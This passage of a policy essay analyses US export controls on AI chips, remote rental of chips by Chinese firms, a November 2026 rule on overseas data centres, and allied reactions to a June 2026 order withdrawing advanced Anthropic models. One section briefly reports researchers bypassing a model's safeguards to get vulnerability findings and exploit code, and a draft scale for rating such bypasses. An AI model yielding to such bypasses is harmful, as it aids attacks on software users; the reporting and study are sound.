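A Chinese developer that has collected a stronger model's answers still needs chips to train its own model on those answers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in Indonesia or Japan.

### Why renting was not exporting

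American export rules apply to things that leave the country, such as machines, programs and technical drawings, and they still apply when American chips move from one foreign country to another. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that these rules did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents a chip uses it remotely and the chip does not move, so in the bureau's view no export took place. The bureau treated remote use of software the same way, as long as the foreign user could not download it or obtain a licence key.

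The first opinion came 13 years before the United States restricted AI chips. After the restrictions began, a data centre in Jakarta could buy Nvidia's chips and let a company in Shanghai use them remotely, and export law applied only to the purchase.

Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale. Introl, which installs data-centre equipment, describes two deals in *Remote Access Security Act*. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwells through Datasection, a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly also used cloud companies that operate legally in other countries, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

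### The AI Diffusion Rule and the gap after it

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to deal with the renting of computing abroad. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy fairly freely, countries such as China could buy nothing, and those in between would get limited supplies through channels that Washington could audit. The aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the best AI, which the rule defined as a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, about ten times the level of GPT-4. The rule also controlled the parameters of some advanced closed models, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sets out.

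According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, some buyers in allied countries would have had to promise not to transfer chips outside the favoured group or rent them out there as a cloud service. For shipments above 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American export rules, the Commerce Department would have had to receive the promise before the chips left. A chip's TPP is the number of calculations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold was about 16,000 H100s.

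In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Quartz (2026) reports that in the meantime Chinese AI companies may have bought Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. At the end of May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence for such chips wherever their offices are. A spokesperson said this had been the law since 2023.

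The guidance came a year late for the chips already shipped. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that data centres could keep using them, and that it was unclear how many had been shipped.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. One policy expert told The Next Web that they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

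The rule controls the chips and stops short of calling cloud computing an export. Wiley reads it as narrowing the 2009 position without fully overturning it. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to a covered customer. Covered customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still allow some rentals.

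"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total across "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's computing among them. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres are networked to share work and data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese lab 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, each site supplies only 7.9 million TPP, but the combined 15.8 million is over the limit.

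The duty depends on "knowledge", which American export rules define broadly. A company has knowledge if it is aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if the company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by never asking who the data centre's tenants are.

The duty also continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, and two years later its new owner rents 1,000 of them to a lab in Beijing. The new owner needs a licence for this new use, even though it had no part in the original purchase. Many American export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this control has no such exception.

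Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot switch off chips already installed abroad, so its main threat is to block further chip sales. This should work well on an operator that wants to keep growing, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

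Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a higher risk there that chips will end up elsewhere. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore open a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, much as secondary sanctions penalise a foreign bank for its customers.

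The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. The US government no longer rations chips for most of the world and now focuses on customers from a few countries and on five places through which chips might reach them.

The rule quickly disrupted business. By 4 December, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. A week before the rule, Nvidia was already holding overseas partners to a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. It then warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits,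 according to Morales (2026), *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

### What operators have to find out

Data centres must now investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. Commerce proposed identity checks for American cloud companies in 2024 but never finished the rule. It has imposed something similar on foreign operators through controls on the chips they buy.

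An operator already has most of the information it needs, namely who is paying and for how many chips. It ordinarily lacks the information to apply the exemption for recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The rule exempts these because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat, but an operator ordinarily cannot see what a customer runs. If a Chinese social media company rents 5,000 chips for recommendations and trains a language model on them at night, the operator's only evidence is what the company tells it and perhaps an odd pattern in the power draw.

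Resellers are another weak point. A data centre might lease 2,000 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which then rents half of them to a Chinese lab. The rule covers this because it counts indirect access, but the data centre's operator sees only the Singaporean customer. The headquarters test also depends on where a company is now, so a start-up like Manus, which moved from China to Singapore, would probably pass as long as it had no Chinese parent.

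The rule also covers only data centres abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to be unaffected, since those chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in the Senate, could close that gap. The gap is less serious for oversight, because an American court can order a provider in Virginia to hand over its records.

### What 12 million TPP can do

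Whether the limit is strict depends on what someone could build while staying under it. For calculations on 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 12 million ÷ 16, or 750,000 trillion calculations a second. Real training jobs lose much of this while chips wait for data, so suppose 40 percent gets used:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations in 90 days

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A cluster at the limit would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations. Matching a leading model in 90 days by the same methods would take about 32,500 H100s, more than forty times the limit. For now, the rule therefore covers anyone abroad who rents enough computing power to train a leading model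 from scratch for a Chinese company. The Diffusion Rule's reporting threshold was 21 times higher than this limit.

The limit stays the same, but the computing needed to train a given model falls as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of about six each year. The table shows how long a cluster at the limit would take to train a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today, if algorithms improve at that rate or at half of it.

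| Years from now | Training time if needs fall threefold a year | If they fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,860 days | 3,860 days |
| 1 | 1,290 days | 640 days |
| 2 | 430 days | 107 days |
| 3 | 143 days | 18 days |

By the end of 2028, at the faster rate, a lab could train the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model in about three and a half months while staying under the limit. At the slower rate, it could do so about a year later. These times are probably too long, because Kaplan's figure is an upper bound for most of the models. A lab that trains on 8-bit numbers also gets about twice as many calculations from the same TPP.

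Commerce could lower the limit, but to hold the training time constant at the faster rate, the limit would have to fall to about 330,000 TPP in two years. That is 21 H100s, or fewer than three ordinary servers, and a great many companies with no interest in frontier AI rent that much. Egan and Heim's training threshold has the same problem. The leading models would be much stronger after two years, so the rule would still help keep Chinese labs behind the frontier, but it would do less to keep them from gaining any particular ability.

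The limit is already generous for running a finished model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 fit on about 18 of them, and 760 could hold about forty copies, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. A company can also split this work between unconnected sites because each copy answers its own prompts, whereas training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Consistent with this, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move their training into China and keep running their models overseas.

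The rentals that led to the rule were much larger than the limit. Even if each Blackwell counted as only one H100, an older and slower chip, INF Tech's rental would be three times the limit and Tencent's about twenty times.

### How much Chinese factories can supply

Training AI inside China requires chips that Chinese companies own. Estimates from around the start of 2026 put domestic supply at the equivalent of a few hundred thousand Nvidia H100s or H200s a year. Huawei planned to ship 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, puts the 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance, so those shipments would be equivalent to about 360,000 H100s. The post also cites the Washington think tank CNAS, which averaged several estimates to get 390,000 H200-equivalents.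 The two figures roughly agree, since the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but one training run needs only a small part of it. If a leading model takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, 390,000 equivalent chips could in theory train a dozen at once. In practice the chips go to many buyers, who need most of them to serve users and run experiments. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but a government that wants one competitive model can concentrate its chips on one lab.

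China's domestic chip supply may also depend partly on a foreign source. According to the forum post, Huawei's 910C is believed to contain processors made illicitly at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If so, the United States can cut off part of Huawei's supply. The November rule also tightens this control, by leaving chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not meant for a data centre. China's small output of the special memory that AI chips need also limits supply. Huawei expects to release the Ascend 960, with performance close to that of Nvidia's H200, at the end of 2027, more than three years after the H200 went on sale.

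### Chips sold and smuggled into China

While Washington was preparing to restrict rentals, it also reopened chip sales to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and a rule followed in January. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and each Chinese buyer must run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would have little chance to confirm that a data centre in China was running these checks.

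The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. That many chips would have about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make this year. Actual exports would depend on how many licences Commerce grants and how many of those Chinese companies use.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that H200 licences and limits on remote access sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule, saying that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is consistent with the H200 sales, because the H200 is a generation older than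 the Blackwell. But if the purpose is to watch what Chinese developers do, selling them chips is worse than renting them computing, for the reasons Egan and Heim gave in 2023.

Smuggling also puts unlicensed chips beyond American oversight. The largest public totals are uncertain because they come from analysts and reporters rather than courts. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips, or more than two years of domestic output at the 2026 rate. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American scrutiny, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion covers purchases, so it is not an estimate of smuggling.

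Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026, which suggests that smugglers cannot meet demand. Restrictions on renting probably help push the price up, because a lab that can no longer rent in Malaysia has more reason to pay a smuggler. That lab would be switching from an operator that keeps records to a supplier that deliberately keeps none. Smuggled chips still come from Nvidia, so this falls short of decoupling in Tan's sense, but nobody outside China can see what a smuggled chip does while it works.

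### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

In one view, close to Sun's and Kyle Chan's, the United States is creating its own competitor by giving Huawei customers who cannot go elsewhere. Each route it closes adds to the pressure to buy from Huawei. If SemiAnalysis is right that training will move into China, the November rule will give Chinese chipmakers orders that would otherwise have gone to Datasection and its competitors.

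The opposing view is that Beijing would have built the industry anyway and that the controls mainly deny it time and good hardware. The best evidence is that China has refused American chips it could have had. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, and Beijing later banned American AI chips to promote domestic ones, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. Trump loosened the American limits further only after the ban. By refusing these chips, Beijing can create a captive market for Huawei without American controls. However, Beijing may have refused them partly because it feared being cut off later, and the American controls of 2022 gave it good reason to.

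Chinese companies do not seem to share their government's preference. They rented Blackwells abroad and paid black-market prices at home, which suggests they would still choose Nvidia. Renting abroad had let them avoid both Beijing's restrictions on buying and Washington's on selling. The November rule removes much of that freedom, and in this respect it helps Beijing's policy.

The two views imply different outcomes for 2027. If the controls drive the build-up, Huawei's orders should jump after the February deadline, and its output should rise as fast as its supply of memory and processors allows. If Beijing drives it, output should follow the plans Huawei had already made, with little change around the deadline. Shortages could hide the difference, because a factory that already sells every chip it can make cannot produce more when orders rise.

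## Whether allies and ordinary customers are leaving too

The November rule on rented chips targets Chinese companies, but American cloud and AI companies also serve ordinary businesses, hospitals and ministries, many of them in allied countries. No government needs to watch these customers closely, but oversight depends on them because their spending decides which providers survive. A few companies with something to hide could not keep a rival cloud provider in business, but a government could by moving its hospitals and tax offices there. That provider could then take customers whom American providers had turned away.

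### Customers who lost a service

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. By autumn the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government.

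In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, this time on its own initiative. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft said its review had found evidence for parts of the story. Microsoft had examined its own business records but not the customer's data, so it needed journalists to find out what the customer was doing. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

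American customers have lost access too. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic had refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, so contractors lost a supplier over a dispute they had no part in.

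### The order of 12 June 2026

The June order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 affected far more people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so it shut out everyone and asked Amazon's cloud to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

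Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the exploit task on eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the order stopped an American company from providing a customer in Paris with a capability that a Chinese company was still offering.

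Commerce often sends private letters telling an exporter that it needs a licence for particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The theory behind it was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use through an API as an export, contrary to the department's long-standing view of remote access. A Harvard Law Review blog essay suggests the government might reply that giving users access amounts to handing over the technology if they can copy the model by distillation, but the essay considers that a stretch. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order thrown out. The November rule went back to controlling chips, which suggests officials did not want to base a permanent system on the June theory.

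The government relaxed the order for Americans first. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July, after 19 days.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 companies got access, each with government approval, and OpenAI had not expected officials to vet customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, the date announced in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

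Anthropic also made commitments that outlast the order. It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and will quickly tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. These commitments may make the models safer, but they also mean that a customer in Madrid or Seoul now waits for a model that the US government has examined first. Congress has not written this process into law, though Anthropic is asking for a statutory one.

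European officials objected within two days. The Commission said the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. She said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

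### What a business would pay to avoid a repeat

Businesses have less reason to leave than a commissioner has to complain, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Most customers only had to use the next best model instead of the best one.

Suppose a software firm in Munich loses €5,000 of work a day when it has to use the weaker model. A nineteen-day interruption would cost it €95,000. If it expects one such interruption every five years, the expected loss is €19,000 a year. That would pay for keeping a second company's model tested and ready, but would cover only a small part of the cost of moving to private servers.

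A contract with OpenAI would protect the firm against an order aimed only at Anthropic. It would help less against an order aimed at American AI developers in general, and the events of late June came close to that, at least for the newest models. An open-weight model would protect against both kinds of order because nobody can withdraw it. Many developers already use open and closed models side by side, so their firms could shift more work to the open model they already have without signing a new contract.

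American firms have some of the same worries. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company whose internal tools send requests to a controlled model could be making an export whenever a foreign employee uses them. A firm in Texas with an engineer from India would have to find out which of its programs call the model, or choose a model less likely to attract an order.

### What Europe has proposed and what it has bought

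The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the law that Virkkunen wanted passed quickly, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The cut-off therefore cannot have caused the proposal, though it may win the act votes. The act starts from a poor position, because European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 percent.

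During that period, Europeans objected to American access to their data but kept choosing American clouds, just as their banks had stayed on SWIFT.

The Act would try to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which would take growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. The EU's share of the world total would still fall if other regions grew faster. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, the Act would also sort cloud services into four levels. The lowest requires the equipment to be in the EU, the second requires proof of independence from non-EU countries, the third adds European ownership, control and staff, and the highest requires control of the whole supply chain. Each government would assess which level each of its public services needs. The Act would also tell public buyers to prefer open-source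 software, which Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software.

None of this is in force. On 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described the act as a proposal. It reported that several European organisations were in favour, while others, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory. Some Europeans think it is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect it to preserve the status quo. They object that it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk to be assessed case by case, although the stated aim was to open up the market.

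The money is larger, but most of it is still to come. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, a little over €4 billion each, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). American companies attracted $159 billion in private AI investment in 2025 alone, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, as EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Since 2022, all countries other than the United States and China have together received a share of new computing power not much larger than that.

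### Sovereign services with American parts

Other governments' programmes vary in how much independence they provide. France's defence ministry has hired the French developer Mistral AI and keeps its military data on French servers. South Korea has HyperCLOVA X, a model trained on Korean language and culture. Canada committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies run key facilities, so those facilities remain subject to American law.

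The Gulf states are working with several partners rather than breaking with any one of them. In February 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed with France on a one-gigawatt data centre in France and joint investment of up to $50 billion. Three months later it made a bigger deal with Washington, described in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), that includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Having several partners protects the UAE against losing one of them, but the chips in both projects will probably be American.

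Arrangements called "sovereign" can therefore give Washington very different powers. The table shows the likely powers under each, assuming the customer runs its own software or a downloaded model. A closed American model can be withdrawn wherever it runs, as Amazon's customers found in June.

| What the customer uses | Who can see the use | What Washington could stop at once | What it could stop later |
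|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's data centre in Europe | The American company | The whole service | Everything |
| A European company's cloud with American chips | The European company | Very little | The next chips |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own American chips | No outside company | Nothing | The next chips |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own Chinese chips | No outside company | Nothing | Very little, though Beijing could stop the next chips |

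A ministry that fears a repeat of June gets most of the protection it wants from the second arrangement. It would still use American chips, but they would keep working for years after a ban on new ones. The seven gigafactories will probably follow this arrangement too, since they are likely to use Nvidia's chips.

### What oversight survives the move

When a customer moves from Microsoft to a European cloud, the new provider collects the same kind of billing records that Microsoft did. The US government loses its easy access to those records, but a European court can still order the provider to produce them. If oversight is meant more to deal with dangerous users than to preserve American power, that may be a small loss.

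The loss is small only if the new provider checks its customers and someone asks for the results. European law does not clearly require that yet. The Commission's proposal describes the EU's existing cybersecurity directive as concerned with technical security. It adds that the rules for banks make banks investigate their cloud providers, rather than making providers investigate their customers. None of the four aims it gives for the new Act concerns who the customers are. A ministry could learn from the four levels how far a foreign government could interfere with its cloud, but not who else was renting machines there.

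American rules partly fill the gap. The November rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so it also covers a provider in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi that rents to a Chinese company. Large Chinese customers therefore can't escape oversight by using a European cloud with Nvidia chips, but other customers could. For example, the rule would not require anyone to check a Belgian company training a dangerous model, because the company has no Chinese parent.

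Monitoring can also help drive customers away. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and admits that this hurts it with customers. A bank in Vienna that accepts the condition leaves a month of its prompts with an American company. If it refuses, it may run a weaker, unmonitored model on its own machines.

### What a shared standard would need

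If allied countries all made their providers do the same checks, customers couldn't escape oversight by changing provider. Egan and Heim wanted this in 2023, with a body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Egan returned to the idea in 2025, recommending that Washington work through multilateral and standard-setting bodies to make its approach legitimate. She also warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage alternative supply chains, a warning that the June order tested a year later.

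The countries would need a common threshold that covers any customer large enough to train a dangerous model, and an agreement about who receives the reports. Heim and colleagues propose sending them to the customer's own government. The Gulf states would have to take part, because if the UAE fills a five-gigawatt campus without checking its tenants, a customer refused in Frankfurt can rent there. The American deal gives Washington some leverage over those checks, although the two sides were still working out its security measures when Egan wrote.

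Governments would also need to agree on when a model is dangerous enough to withdraw. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is drafting a scale for judging methods that bypass a model's safeguards. It rates a method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' method would score low on added ability, since every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Outsiders would need to apply the scale because it would be used to judge the companies writing it, but officials in June had no agreed scale.

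Allies have the least reason to sign if the agreement only adds duties, because they would be building a monitoring system with the country that had just cut them off. Just Security recommends formal agreements among like-minded states that also guarantee access, though none exists for AI. The model is the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail.

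For AI, a guarantee might mean 30 days' notice before a government cuts off an ally, or a rule that allies get access on the same day as Americans. The US government would object that it cannot wait 30 days to cut off access to a model that helps people attack power grids. An emergency exception would meet that objection, but the June order was itself an emergency measure, so a guarantee with that exception might have little effect. Equal treatment would restrict Washington less. The government could still withdraw a dangerous model from everyone within 90 minutes, but American companies would lose access too, which gives officials a reason to be sure the withdrawal is necessary.

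Egan's own plan would not remove allies' doubts. She wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, supply others with less than frontier capability, and offer them useful applications so that they feel less need for their own computing. Privacy technology would address their worries about data. The plan would deliberately keep most partners dependent, and a government that remembers what happened in June may want a reserve of its own.

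The nearest AI equivalent of an emergency oil reserve is a downloaded model on government servers, with staff who know how to run it. A health ministry that keeps one threatens nobody, but the engineers it trains and the software it pays for make it easier for other users, some of whom may be dangerous, to do without a provider.
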